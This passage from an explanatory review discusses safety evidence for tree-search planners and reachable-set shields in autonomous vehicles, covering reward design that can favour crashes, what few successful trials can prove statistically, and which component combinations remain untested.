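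Without a bonus, the published reward can score a crash higher than safe driving. A plan that follows the driver's command for 12 steps and then hits a wall earns 12 points, while creeping forward safely for all 16 steps earns only 8.8. Creeping forward scores higher only once the wall is eight steps away, because following the command then earns at most 8. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle is by then 0.8 metres from the wall. That is enough room for a vehicle that slows down quickly, but it could be far too little for a heavier or faster one. The test vehicle also had separate safety software, so the search may not be the only reason for the clean run.

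### What a few successful runs can prove

A small number of trials provides little evidence about rare accidents. The planner succeeded in all four spacecraft trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that a robot has an accident on fewer than one trip in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent trips without an accident. The tracked vehicle's result can't be used to estimate a failure rate this way, because Riviere and colleagues chose which run to publish.

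These trials are better evidence about computing speed. A planner that works only in a slowed-down simulator would fail almost immediately on a moving vehicle, so even a short drive shows that the planner runs fast enough. Physical tests also reveal errors in the model that a simulator with the same errors would hide, such as the slow steering in the lane-swap experiment.

A working set-based check keeps a car safe no matter how poor its planner is, so accident-free driving with such a check is not evidence for tree search.

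### Testing all the parts together

None of these trials combined a learning agent, a tree-search shield and reachable sets for the obstacles. Krasowski's lane-changing agent learned and used reachable sets, but had no tree search. Sheng and colleagues used a tree search, but their planner did not learn a policy, and a pedestrian can be outside the areas it predicts. Riviere and colleagues used a human driver instead of a learning agent, on a course with stationary obstacles.

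Someone may have tested the full combination elsewhere. The search for these trials relied on the titles of known papers and did not cover new trials from 2025 and 2026.
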